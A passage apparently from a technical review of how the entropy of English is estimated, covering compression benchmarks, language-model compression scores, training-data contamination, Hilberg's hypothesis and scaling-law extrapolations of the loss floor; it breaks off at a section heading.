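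They tested on the last chapter of the first volume, which has 46,137 characters. PPM scored 2.40 bits per character without training and 1.60 after training on the rest of the series. Replacing common letter pairs such as "th" with single symbols reduced this to 1.49, and adding Jefferson's own writings to the training text reduced it further to 1.46. Adding the Brown Corpus instead reduced it only to 1.48, even though that almost doubled the training text. They tried several ways of replacing letter pairs and used the best, but the others scored within 0.02 bits of it, so this choice made little difference to the result.

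On the short passage that Cover and King's subjects had bet on, the trained program scored 1.73 bits per character, within the range of the individual gamblers' scores. Word-based models were also improving. Mahoney cites a score of 1.22 for a model that Ronald Rosenfeld published in 1996.

### Compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia

Since 2006, many developers have competed to compress a file called enwik9. Mahoney's *About the Test Data* describes it as the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia from 3 March 2006. The first 100 million bytes form a smaller test file, enwik8.

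Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the size of the compressed file plus the size of the decompression program. The best total fell from 128.0 million bytes (1.02 bits per byte) in July 2009 to 107.3 million bytes (0.86 bits per byte) as of 25 March 2026, a drop of 16%.

The leading program is the October 2023 version of Fabrice Bellard's nncp. It uses a transformer, but the compressed file doesn't include the weights. The program starts with an untrained network and repeatedly predicts the next piece of the file, encodes it, and trains on it. The decompressor starts with the same untrained network and repeats the same training on the text it has recovered so far. Compression and decompression each take almost three days on a graphics card.

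Byron Knoll's cmix is in second place, at 108.2 million bytes. It combines the predictions of many small models and gives more weight to those that have recently been accurate. Knoll released a new neural compressor, jax-compress, in March 2026. It placed fourth, at 113.4 million bytes, so the 2023 record still stood.

The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter funds, pays for smaller versions of the same file but limits memory to 10 gigabytes and running time to about 50 hours. Its *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists a record of 110.8 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte, which Kaido Orav and Knoll set in September 2024. The record still stood in April 2026. The prize originally used enwik8, where the total fell from 1.47 bits per character in March 2006 to 1.22 in November 2017.

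The Hutter Prize rules explicitly allow contestants to tune their programs to one file, enwik9. Some contestants have written dictionaries for it by hand, and some reorder its articles to put similar ones next to each other. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suggests that recent entries are probably overfit to enwik9, and asks whether such programs learn syntax and meaning or only formatting.

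Overfitting makes a record less informative about other English text, but it doesn't invalidate the bound for this file. The total includes the program, which must contain anything a contestant has learned from the file. For instance, *cmix-obias*, a 2026 entry, contains a small network that its developer trained in advance, and the network's 23,002 bytes of weights count toward the total.

### Pretrained language models

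A language model trained on a large part of the internet can compress text much further. *LLMZip* (2023) used LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and reached 0.709 bits per character on a megabyte of text8. Text8 is a sample of Wikipedia reduced to lowercase letters and spaces, so it has the same 27 symbols as the human experiments. The score is far below the best human figure of 1.22, though the two were measured on different texts.

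Delétang and colleagues tested larger models on enwik9. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, compressed it to 8.3% of its original size, or 0.66 bits per byte. Versions with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters reached 10.2% and 11.3%.

These scores are probably higher than necessary, because the researchers cut the file into 2,048-byte pieces and the models started each piece without seeing the text before it. The same cuts raised gzip's score from 32.3% to 48.1%.

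Recent work has mostly tried to compress text well with smaller models. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combines a small language model with simpler context models and reports 0.939 bits per byte on enwik8, not counting the language model's size. FineZip, an earlier system, scored 1.024 with a model 60 times larger. Nacrith scored 0.723 on a document published after its language model's training ended.

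Another approach is to adapt a model to the kind of text it will compress. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports smaller files when the model uses adapters, small sets of extra weights, trained on matching text. Teahan and Cleary had found the same benefit from training on books by the same author.

The main bounds, in order, are:

| Year | Predictor | Test text | Symbols | Bits per character or byte | Model size included? |
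|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Word trigrams, Brown and colleagues | Brown Corpus | 95 | 1.75 | No |
| 1996 | PPM, Teahan and Cleary | Last chapter of *Jefferson the Virginian* | 27 | 1.46 | No |
| 2009 | Best program in the Wikipedia benchmark | enwik9 | All bytes | 1.02 | Yes |
| 2023 | LLaMA-7B, *LLMZip* | 1 MB of text8 | 27 | 0.71 | No |
| 2023 | Chinchilla 70B, Delétang and colleagues | enwik9 | All bytes | 0.66 | No |
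| 2023 | nncp v3.2, still first in March 2026 | enwik9 | All bytes | 0.86 | Yes |
| 2026 | Nacrith, Tacconelli | enwik8 | All bytes | 0.94 | No |
| 2026 | Nacrith, Tacconelli | Document newer than the model | All bytes | 0.72 | No |

The first three rows are now out of date. Scores between 0.6 and 0.75 bits per byte are common for large models, including the 0.638 for Kimi-K2-Base cited in the first section. But the rows differ in text, alphabet and accounting, and each of these can change a score by more than the gap between neighbouring rows.

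### Counting the weights

The largest accounting difference is whether the score includes the model's size. The table below adds it to the compressed size of enwik9, using two bytes per parameter for Llama, Chinchilla and the transformer, as Delétang and colleagues do. *ts_zip*, another compressor by Bellard, uses a pretrained network with 169 million parameters at one byte each.

| Predictor | Compressed text (MB) | Program or weights (MB) | Bits per byte, text only | Bits per byte, both |
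|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322.6 | 0.04 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| nncp v3.2 | 106.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 170 | 7 | 1.36 | 1.42 |
| ts_zip, 169 million parameters | 135.4 | 169 | 1.08 | 2.44 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 89 | 14,000 | 0.71 | 113 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 83 | 140,000 | 0.66 | 1,121 |

When the model's weights are counted, Chinchilla turns a one-gigabyte file into 140 gigabytes, and ts_zip is only slightly better than gzip. The total per symbol is the cross-entropy plus the model's size divided by the text's length. For Chinchilla, the second term falls from 1,120 bits per byte on one gigabyte of text to 0.11 on ten terabytes. If both programs kept their present rates, Chinchilla would overtake nncp at almost 6 terabytes. The real crossing point would be later, because nncp would continue to learn.

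This accounting favours small models on small files. *L3TC* (2024) compressed enwik9 to 16.0% of its original size with a network of 13 million parameters, or 18.4% counting the network itself. Tsai (2026) reports about 18% with a language model and no additional training, and calls this a new state of the art for the adjusted rate. That may be true among pretrained language models, but nncp's total is 10.7%.

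*Parameter Golf* describes a public contest in March 2026 in which OpenAI limited each language model to 16 million bytes instead of adding the size of its weights to its score. Counting the weights of a model within that limit would add at most 0.13 bits per byte on a file the size of enwik9.

Researchers disagree about whether the weights should count toward the compressed size. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) argues that they should not in Shannon's formulation, where the model can be as complex as the sender and receiver like if they agree on it beforehand and don't change it. Delétang and colleagues count the weights because they want to measure how well a model generalizes, and a large enough model could store its data.

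The first view is the right one for estimating the entropy rate, because the ideal predictor in the definition already knows the source, and the definition doesn't count the bits needed to describe that knowledge. Scheibner and colleagues similarly argue that an estimate from a model trained in advance is closer to what people usually mean by the entropy of English than one from a compressor that starts with no prior knowledge.

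A compressor that starts with no knowledge of English uses extra bits while it learns the language. For example, nncp compresses enwik8 to 1.19 bits per byte and enwik9, which is ten times longer, to 0.85. Some of the improvement may come from differences between the articles, but much of it must come from spreading those extra bits over more text.

A bound that leaves out the weights is valid, however, only if the model was built without the test text. Otherwise, the total must include everything the decoder uses. Brown and colleagues' cheating model, for example, assigns probability one to the test sample, but it has to contain the sample, so it has no advantage once its size is counted.

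A program may still learn during the test, as nncp does, if it predicts each symbol before training on it, because the decoder can then repeat the same steps. If the program trains on the whole test file before compressing it, the compressed file must also contain the changes to the weights.

### Test text in the training data

The requirement for unseen text is hard to meet with enwik9, which has been public since 2006. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 0.66 bits per byte may partly reflect memorization of particular articles. A model that could reproduce a tenth of a file using no bits, and needed 0.73 bits per byte for the rest, would also average 0.66.

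The published scores are not enough to measure the effect of memorization, because the texts a model saw in training and the texts it didn't are usually of different kinds. LLaMA-7B scored 0.709 bits on text8, and *Llamazip* (2025) reports that the same method gave 0.843 bits on a document that was probably not in the training data. The difference of 0.13 bits may come from memorization, or the second document may have been harder to predict.

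Nacrith, by contrast, compresses the newer document better, scoring 0.723 on it and 0.939 on enwik8. Tacconelli takes the score on the newer document as confirmation that the gains are not due to memorization. It does show that a small model can compress at least one new document very well. But enwik8 is full of markup that an ordinary document lacks, so comparing the two scores doesn't show how much of enwik8 the model remembered. A better test would compare many texts of the same kind from just before and just after the end of training.

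*Llamazip* suggests that unusually strong compression might reveal whether a document was in a model's training set. Its tests included three documents published after the release of Llama 3, which could not have been in the model's training data. If the method works reliably, it could also screen test texts for entropy estimates. A recent publication date doesn't fully guarantee that a text is new to the model, because new documents can quote old ones.

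A result from Delétang and colleagues shows why overlap between training and test data matters. They trained a transformer with 38 million parameters on enwik8, and it compressed enwik9 to 6.4% of its original size, or 0.51 bits per byte. This beats Chinchilla 70B with less than a thousandth of the parameters, but enwik8 is the first tenth of enwik9, so the model was tested partly on its training data.

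Even if the model recalled that tenth perfectly, it would still be compressing the rest to 0.57 bits per byte, far below what the best programs built for this file achieve. The overlap alone therefore doesn't explain the figure, which would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it as a bound. Adding the size of the model's weights to the compressed file gives 14% of the original size, or 1.12 bits per byte, which would be a valid bound regardless of what the model had memorized.

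### Markup, repetition and the choice of symbols

A valid bound for a file can still be a poor estimate for English prose if the file contains other things. enwik9 includes page headers, dates, identification numbers, web addresses, and the codes that mark links and tables. A closing bracket takes almost no bits to encode, but it counts as a character in the average. If a fifth of a file were markup that needed 0.1 bits per character and the rest were prose that needed 0.9, the average would be 0.74, well below the figure for the prose. Identification numbers raise the average because they are almost random.

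Repeated text lowers the score too. Wikipedia in 2006 had thousands of nearly identical articles about American towns, which a program had written from census tables. Once a compressor has seen a few hundred of them, only the names and numbers are uncertain. These articles are predictable because they follow a template, so a score from a file that contains them doesn't apply to novels. *Haiku to Opus* removed the markup from enwik9, so its text is closer to ordinary English, but its scores aren't comparable with the benchmark.

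The choice of symbols has a smaller effect. Teahan and Cleary found that converting full text to 27 symbols improved compression by about 10%. If the same ratio held for the Brown Corpus, the trigram model's 1.75 bits per character would fall to about 1.58.

Errors in a text also raise its estimated entropy, because they are hard to predict and a lossless compressor has to reproduce them exactly. Teahan and Cleary used a widely shared copy of *Far from the Madding Crowd* that contained many typing mistakes, and a corrected edition compressed 3% better.

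### How much lower the entropy could be

The models discussed here give an upper bound of about 0.7 to 0.85 bits per character for general English, measured on documents outside their training data. Larger models have probably reached lower values, but most of their published scores are on text they may have been trained on.

Past judgements of how close the best scores are to the irreducible entropy have proved unreliable. In 1996, Teahan and Cleary concluded that large improvements in machine models might be difficult. The best score on 27 symbols has since halved, from 1.46 on the chapter they tested to 0.709 on text8, although the texts differ.

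A slowdown in the records isn't good evidence of a floor either. The total for nncp fell from 125.8 million bytes in May 2019 to 110.2 million in April 2021 and 107.3 million in October 2023, with no improvement by March 2026. The slowdown may reflect the contest's rules and the contestants' patience. Chinchilla's compressed file for enwik9 was only 83 million bytes. Chinchilla may have memorized some articles, but a program that must learn English from a single gigabyte is clearly at a disadvantage. *Information Capacity* (2025), which compares open models by text compression and computing cost, likewise finds that larger models compress text better.

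An upper bound can be far above the true entropy. A file with a billion digits of π is an extreme case. No compressor in the benchmark would find a pattern in the digits, so each would need about 3.32 bits per digit, the same as for rolls of a fair ten-sided die. But a short program can calculate π, so an ideal predictor would have no uncertainty about any digit. The bound of 3.32 would be correct, even though the true value would be zero. To estimate how far the entropy of English lies below the best scores so far, researchers have to assume something about how the scores would continue to fall with more context, larger models or more data.

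## Whether the entropy rate settles as context grows

The entropy rate is the limit of uncertainty per character as context grows without bound, but human guessers, compressors and language models all use finite contexts. With more context, uncertainty per character may level off at a positive value, or it may keep falling towards zero, in which case someone who had read enough of a text could predict the rest almost perfectly.

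### Hilberg's hypothesis

Shannon thought his results were approaching a plateau at around 100 letters. Hilberg replotted them and saw a power law instead. He proposed that conditional entropy falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of characters already known.

If the nth character adds c/√n bits, a text of N characters has a total entropy of about 2c√N bits, so a text four times as long would contain only twice as much information. If the curve passes through Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits at 100 letters, c is 13. A novel of a million characters would then contain about 26,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes, compared with a million bits at a steady one bit per character. Near the end of the novel, each new bit would take 77 characters. This implies that long texts become almost deterministic, which Dębowski calls a dubious condition.

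Later researchers kept the power law and added a linear term for the entropy rate h:

H(N) ≈ hN + BN^β, with β between 0 and 1

The conditional entropy then approaches the entropy rate h, and the excess over h shrinks as N^(β−1). Hilberg's original proposal is the case h = 0 and β = 1/2. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* defines the law so that it can hold for any value of h.

In this form, the hypothesis is about memory. Take two adjacent blocks of N characters each. The information that one gives about the other is

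2H(N) − H(2N) ≈ (2 − 2^β)BN^β

The entropy rate h drops out of the information shared by adjacent blocks of text because the linear terms cancel. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) states the conjecture as a power-law growth of this shared information. A source with a finite number of internal states can't produce such growth, because its state can carry only a limited amount of information from one block to the next. Confirming the conjecture would rule out a large class of simple models of language, but it would not show whether the entropy rate is zero.

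### A toy source with unlimited memory

The Santa Fe process, which Dębowski devised in 2002, has this kind of memory and a positive entropy rate. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) uses it as the main example. Each token pairs a fact's number with its value, 0 or 1. Coin flips fix the values of infinitely many facts before the text begins. The source then picks fact numbers at random, some far more often than others. A text might begin (1, 0), (3, 1), (1, 0), (2, 1). Fact 1 has the value 0 in the first token, so it must have the value 0 whenever it appears again.

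The picks follow Zipf's law, so the probability of the k-th most common item is proportional to 1/k^α. For words in real text, α is close to 1. With α = 2 in the toy source, the number of the next fact always carries 2.36 bits of uncertainty, because the picks are independent. The fact's value adds one bit if the fact is new and none if it has appeared before.

After 100 tokens, a typical text has mentioned about 13 different facts, and the probability that the next fact is new is about 7%. The conditional entropy is 2.36 + 0.07 = 2.43 bits. After 10,000 tokens, the text has mentioned about 138 facts, the probability of a new one is 0.7%, and the conditional entropy is 2.37 bits. The excess over 2.36 bits shrinks as 1/√n, as Hilberg proposed, but the conditional entropy's limit is 2.36 bits.

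In *Multiperiodic Processes*, Dębowski (2023) built a companion to the Santa Fe process with an entropy rate of zero. Each number recurs on a fixed cycle, and only the starting point of the cycle is random. Once a number has appeared, its starting point is known and it provides no further information, so total entropy grows only as new numbers appear. Dębowski thinks this source is too rigid to be a useful model of language, but it can have the same Zipf distribution and the same power-law growth in distinct symbols as the Santa Fe process. Finding either pattern in real text therefore can't establish whether the entropy rate is positive.

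### Evidence from compression and repetition

Takahira and colleagues compressed longer and longer stretches of text in six languages with a version of PPM, then extrapolated the bits per character to infinite length with two curves. The first was the power law with a constant, An^(β−1) + h. The second, a stretched exponential, is the exponential of the same expression and approaches its limit more slowly.

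| Corpus | Characters | Bits per character at full length | Limit, power law | Limit, stretched exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 7.8 billion | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 113 million | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| *Le Monde* | 727 million | 1.49 | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| *People's Daily*, Chinese script | 102 million | 4.93 | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| *People's Daily*, pinyin | 248 million | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1.67 |

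The stretched exponential fitted better on all seven English newspaper and newswire corpora, and Takahira and colleagues concluded that entropy rates are probably positive but about 20% lower than previously reported. The choice of curve greatly affects the limit, moving it by a quarter of a bit for the *Wall Street Journal*. On the pinyin text, the power law gives a limit slightly above a rate the compressor had already reached. The stretched exponential can't give a limit of zero on any data, because an exponential is always positive, so its positive limits are not evidence against Hilberg's conjecture.

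The compressor also predicts each character from at most the 32 characters before it. Its score keeps improving on longer files because it collects better statistics, and a program that could use more distant text might have a lower limit. Language models score 0.7 to 0.85 bits per character on other unseen English documents, below the table's limits for English.

Evidence from repeated passages seemed to support Hilberg's hypothesis. In simple random sources, the length of the longest repeated passage grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Dębowski found that in English, French and German it grows roughly as the cube of the logarithm. He later proved that this pattern implies a zero rate for a different quantity, Rényi entropy, which gives much more weight to the most probable outcomes.

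A source can have high Shannon entropy and low Rényi entropy. Suppose it prints a fixed passage of 1,000 characters 1% of the time, and otherwise prints 1,000 characters with one bit of uncertainty each. The Shannon entropy is about 990 bits. The relevant Rényi entropy is minus the logarithm of the chance that two independent outputs match. That chance is at least 0.01 × 0.01, so the Rényi entropy is at most 13.3 bits, however long the passages are. Occasional long quotations can therefore make the Rényi rate zero while most of the text remains unpredictable. In *Multiperiodic Processes*, Dębowski warns that claims of a zero entropy rate may be spurious for this reason, among others.

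### Language models at 10,000 characters

In December 2025, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek extended Shannon's curve to contexts a hundred times longer. They used three published models, OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B, and trained a fourth, DCLM 1.7B, which could read only 2,048 tokens. They averaged the surprisal at each position across 30,000 web pages from C4, each at least 4,096 tokens long. This average, which they call the code length, is an upper bound on the conditional entropy at that position given all the text before it.

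At 100 characters, the code lengths were within Shannon's bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits. They kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, without a plateau in any of the four models. Beyond 1,000 characters, the code lengths from three of the four agreed almost perfectly. However, they fell much more slowly than Hilberg's hypothesis predicts, since a 1/√n law would reduce the value tenfold between 100 and 10,000 characters.

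The result depends on genre. Scheibner and colleagues found that code length also kept falling on English Wikipedia, though more slowly than on C4. On poems from Project Gutenberg, code length was much higher and seemed to level off within the roughly 8,000 characters they tested. They leave open whether poetry has less long-range structure or the models had learned less about it.

About half of the decline at long contexts came from a growing group of tokens that the model could predict almost with certainty. The rest came from a gradual fall in uncertainty about the other tokens. Long contexts were also the last thing the models learned to use. During training, the DCLM model's code length at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its performance at long contexts was still improving. The measured curve is therefore probably furthest above the true one at long contexts,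 and the true one may fall faster. (Training a model on short contexts can raise a fitted floor for a similar reason.)

The C4 evidence does not separate the effect of longer context from the effect of position on the page. Each passage began within about 100 characters of the start of a page, so a token with more context was also further down its page. If the later parts of long web pages are more repetitive, code length would fall even for a model that made no use of distant text. Predicting the same tokens with shorter and longer contexts would separate the two effects. This is less of a problem for the Wikipedia result because the researchers cut long articles into several passages, many of which began partway through.

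Agreement between the models doesn't show that they are close to the true entropy. For three of the four, the average uncertainty in their predictions closely matched their actual code length at long contexts, but a mediocre predictor can produce the same match. For example, a model of the three-letter toy source that ignores the previous letter has an average uncertainty exactly equal to its loss, even though that loss is above the entropy rate.

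Cagnetta and colleagues add that models trained on other text can't be expected to converge to the entropy of the corpus they are tested on. This is a fair reason not to treat the curves as the entropy itself, but they are still upper bounds on it, except on any test pages the models saw in training.

### Direct links or a shared topic

Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without using a language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurred a given distance apart and calculated the mutual information, which is how much knowing one character reduces the uncertainty about the other. It dropped steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters and then declined slowly. On C4, the slow decline was roughly proportional to the distance to the power −0.12, so a tenfold increase in distance reduced the mutual information by only 24%. On Wikipedia, the mutual information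 was smaller and seemed to drop more abruptly beyond 1,000 characters.

One proposed explanation for a code length that keeps falling as context grows is that characters depend directly on others thousands of positions back. If nothing depended directly on text beyond some fixed distance, an ideal predictor would stop improving once its context reached that distance.

The alternative resembles a mean-field model in physics. Every passage has a hidden property, such as its topic or style, which affects all its words. As the text goes on, a reader identifies this property more precisely and so predicts better, even though distant words have no direct effect on one another. The long tail in the mutual information fits this model too. For example, a page written mostly in capitals would produce correlations between characters at any distance.

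If the mean-field picture is right, code length should eventually level off at the entropy of text whose topic and style are fully known. Scheibner and colleagues saw no plateau on C4, so they infer that this entropy must be less than half a bit per character. It would then be well below the best scores in the previous section, but still possibly above zero.

### From entropy decay to learning curves

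A power-law decline in uncertainty would also help explain why a language model's loss falls as a power of its training data. Dębowski's 2025 paper derives this in three steps:

1. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, new words keep appearing in a text at a rate that declines as a power of its length. This growth in vocabulary is called Heaps' law. The proof requires that occurrences of the same word don't cluster too strongly.
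2. If text has the structure of a Santa Fe process, each new item brings fresh information, so the conditional entropy approaches its limit no faster than new items become rare. This is a form of Hilberg's hypothesis.
3. A model that contains n bits of information can save at most n bits when encoding a text. Limited training data or limited size therefore keeps its loss above the entropy rate by at least an amount that follows a power law.

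The third step is that the excess loss can't fall faster than the amount of data to the power −(1 − β), or the model's size to the power −(1/β − 1). Compression experiments suggest that β is about 0.8, which gives maximum exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for size. But in measured scaling laws, the exponent for data is larger than the exponent for size. Dębowski suggests that the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much information a model holds, since each parameter can store many bits or few.

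The second step is the weakest, because real text doesn't obviously consist of independent facts with fixed values. Dębowski leaves open why Hilberg's hypothesis should hold for language. The derivation limits how quickly the loss can approach the entropy rate, but it doesn't predict that rate, because it works for any value.

Cagnetta and colleagues instead predict the exponent from measurements of real text. Suppose the conditional entropy approaches its limit as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens, and the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance as n^(−κ). Counts from P training tokens have random errors of about 1/√P, so a model can detect a correlation only out to the distance where n^(−κ) equals 1/√P. This gives a usable context of about P^(1/(2κ)) tokens. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss is the conditional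 entropy still to be removed by longer context, which shrinks as

P^(−γ/(2κ))

They measured γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88 on TinyStories, a collection of AI-written children's stories, so ten times the data should make the usable context 3.7 times longer and reduce the excess loss by 35%. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265 and κ was 0.94, so the same increase in data should reduce the excess loss by 28%.

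The predicted exponents, 0.185 and 0.141, matched the learning curves of models trained from scratch. The match is more convincing than an ordinary fit because the theory has no parameter that can be adjusted to those curves. Different neural-network designs also gave nearly the same γ on the same text, as expected if γ is a property of the text.

But even with the largest datasets, the test could use only a few tens of tokens of context, or a few sentences. On WikiText, correlations followed a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might change for models with more data.

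The experiments also don't show whether the limit is zero. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted γ to the loss without first subtracting an estimate of the entropy rate. A pure power law can fit a short range well even if the full curve later levels off, in which case the true γ would be larger than the fitted one.

### Entropy from random trees

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) tried to derive the entropy from how texts are organized. They first measured the loss of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 925 Reddit stories. The loss was 2.56 nats per token, or 0.92 bits per character at four characters per token.

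The theory treats a text as a tree. A story divides into a few main parts, each part into smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. The model divides a chunk by placing K − 1 dividers among its tokens, with every placement equally likely, and then divides each resulting piece the same way. A piece stops dividing when it is a single token or when the dividers all fall at its ends.

With three tokens and K = 2, for example, the single divider has four possible positions. Two leave the text whole. The other two separate one token from a pair, and the divider for the pair then has three possible positions. This makes 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 trees, with an entropy of ln 4 + ½ ln 3 = 1.94 nats. For long texts, the entropy is proportional to the number of tokens, at a rate that depends only on K. The rate is about 1.1 nats per token for K = 2, 2.1 for K = 3, 2.5 for K = 4 and 2.7 for K = 5. The rate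 for K = 4 is almost equal to the measured 2.56.

To choose K, Zhong and colleagues had a language model divide stories into at most K meaningful pieces at each level, for several values of K, and compared the sizes of the pieces with those in random trees. They did not choose K to match the measured loss. For the Reddit stories, K = 4 fitted clearly best, with a mismatch of 0.054, compared with 0.121 for K = 3 and 0.111 for K = 5. An earlier study of how people remember stories had also suggested four. The best value of K was 2 for AI-written children's stories, 3 for human-written ones and 6 for modern poetry, and the measured losses rose in the same order.

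This is better evidence than a direct fit to the loss, but the choice of K isn't always so clear. For the AI-written stories, the mismatch was 0.144 for K = 2 and 0.160 for K = 3. Even trees generated by the random model had a mismatch of 0.133 on texts that short. Whether the theory predicts 1.1 or 2.1 nats per token therefore depends on a difference of 0.016 in the fit.

A deeper problem is that the tree records where the divisions fall but leaves out the words. If a story's structure accounted for 2.5 of its 2.56 nats per token, someone who knew only the sizes of its parts would need just 0.06 more nats per token to reproduce the story. That can't be right, since countless different stories could have parts of the same sizes.

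The calculation gives such a high value partly because it counts differences that don't exist in the text. With K = 4, there are ten ways to place the three dividers in a two-token chunk, which contributes 2.30 nats. Four of the ten keep the pair together and six separate it. The text shows only whether the pair is separated, which has an entropy of 0.67 nats. Small chunks are the most common, so this overcounting has a large effect on the total.

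Real divisions are also less random than the theory assumes. In 26 transcribed oral narratives, the language model's divisions recovered 73% of the clauses a linguist marked, while random divisions recovered 2%. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy is sensitive to how small chunks divide and that the theory has no model of word choice. The trend across genres may still be real, since texts with more complicated structures could well be harder to predict. But the near-match between 2.5 and 2.56 doesn't explain why English has the entropy it does.

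### Why no sample gives a general lower bound

Suppose a future model showed a perfectly flat code length from 10,000 characters to 10 million. Even then, the entropy rate could be zero.

A predictor's score can plateau well above the true entropy rate as context grows, as pseudorandom text shows. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a much longer output that no fast test can distinguish from true randomness. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) gives the example of an output of ten billion bits, which gzip would almost never shrink. If the seed has 256 bits, the whole output has at most 256 bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of it, so the entropy per output bit is almost zero. Yet every practical predictor would score about one bit per output bit at every context length.

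Unlike the digits of π, this output would stay unpredictable in practice even to someone who knew exactly how the generator worked, because they would have to find the right seed among 2^256 possibilities. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) formalizes this idea as time-bounded entropy, the unpredictability that remains for an observer with limited computing time. For cryptographically secure generators, it is nearly as high as for true randomness. Ordinary prose is surely not pseudorandom in this strict sense, but it could contain regularities that take too much computation for any practical model to find. The lowest loss real models can reach may therefore be higher than the entropy rate.

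Limited data creates a separate obstacle, even with unlimited computing power. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered methods that give a lower bound on entropy from N independent samples and work with high confidence for every possible source. They proved that such a bound can almost never exceed

ln(2kN²) nats

where a larger k makes exceptions rarer.

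The proof uses the birthday problem. N passages that are all different could come from an endless supply, but they could also come from a fixed list of about 2kN² passages, because N draws from a list that long would rarely produce a repeat. The entropy of a source with such a list is at most the logarithm of the list's length, so a lower bound that works for every source cannot exceed that value.

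With a billion passages and k = 100, the guaranteed lower bound for an entire passage is at most 47 nats, or 67 bits. For passages of 1,000 characters, that is at most 0.067 bits per character, about a tenth of the best upper bounds. The maximum per character is even lower for longer passages.

McAllester and Stratos show that upper bounds don't have this limitation, and they note that stronger lower bounds may be possible with assumptions about the source. Shannon assumed an ideal guesser, and Takahira and colleagues assumed a curve for how compression improves with length. Scaling-law estimates of irreducible entropy rely on an assumed formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow.

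## Extrapolating the floor from scaling laws

Since 2020, researchers have estimated how far the floor lies below the best measured scores by fitting scaling laws to the losses of many models and extrapolating to infinite model size and data. Takahira and colleagues also extrapolated from compressor scores, but to longer texts rather than larger models.

### Power laws that fall to zero

The best-known early formulas had no floor at all. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. (Their parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers.) On logarithmic axes, the losses fell along straight lines, which correspond to power laws:

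L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss in nats per token, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The first formula applies when only model size limits the loss, the second when only data does, and the third when compute does and the model is the best size for that compute.

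In the first formula, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, at every scale. The predicted loss falls to 1 nat per token at 88 trillion parameters and to half a nat at about 9,000 times that size, and it approaches zero as the parameter count increases further.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the lines flattening, but they wrote that the trends must eventually level off because natural language has non-zero entropy. They did not know the value of the floor, but thought it was much smaller than any loss they had reached.

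Whether the entropy rate of language is positive is an open question, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Most of their models read 1,024 tokens at a time, and the uncertainty that remains after such a short context is surely above zero.

They also described a thought experiment in which someone adds random tokens to every training context. This raises the loss by a constant that no model can remove. The distance above that constant is a better measure of performance than the total loss, and even a small reduction in the loss might be a large improvement in quality.

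### An estimate from two crossing lines

The formulas for compute and data also contradict each other at large scales, and Kaplan and colleagues used the contradiction to guess the entropy of text. They had found that the most efficient way to use ten times the compute is to make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. With data growing this slowly, the loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03) under the data formula, where C is compute, but the compute formula predicts that it falls as C^(−0.050).

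The compute and data trend lines have different slopes, so they must cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the available data allows, so at least one of the trends must fail by that point. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at around 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token. They suggested that a model at this point might have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy per token. At WebText2's 4.3 characters per token, that is 0.57 bits per character.

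"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" calls its estimate of the crossing point highly uncertain, and the result depends heavily on which of the paper's two rounded formulas for data growth is used. If data grows with compute as 20 billion × C^0.27 tokens, where C is in petaflop-days, the losses predicted from compute and from data meet at about 11,000 petaflop-days and 1.67 nats per token. With 40 billion × C^0.26, they meet at about 107,000 petaflop-days and 1.49 nats per token.

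The crossing also may not mark the entropy of text. Henighan and colleagues found the same kind of crossing for small images in the reducible loss, which is what remains after subtracting their estimate of the floor. The lines crossed while some of this loss remained, so the crossing does not mark the entropy of images. Henighan and colleagues suggested that larger models learn more efficiently from each token until the compute trend bends and merges with the data trend. If the same is true of text, the 1.7 nats at which the two fitted lines meet is not an estimate of its entropy.

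### A constant for images but not for language

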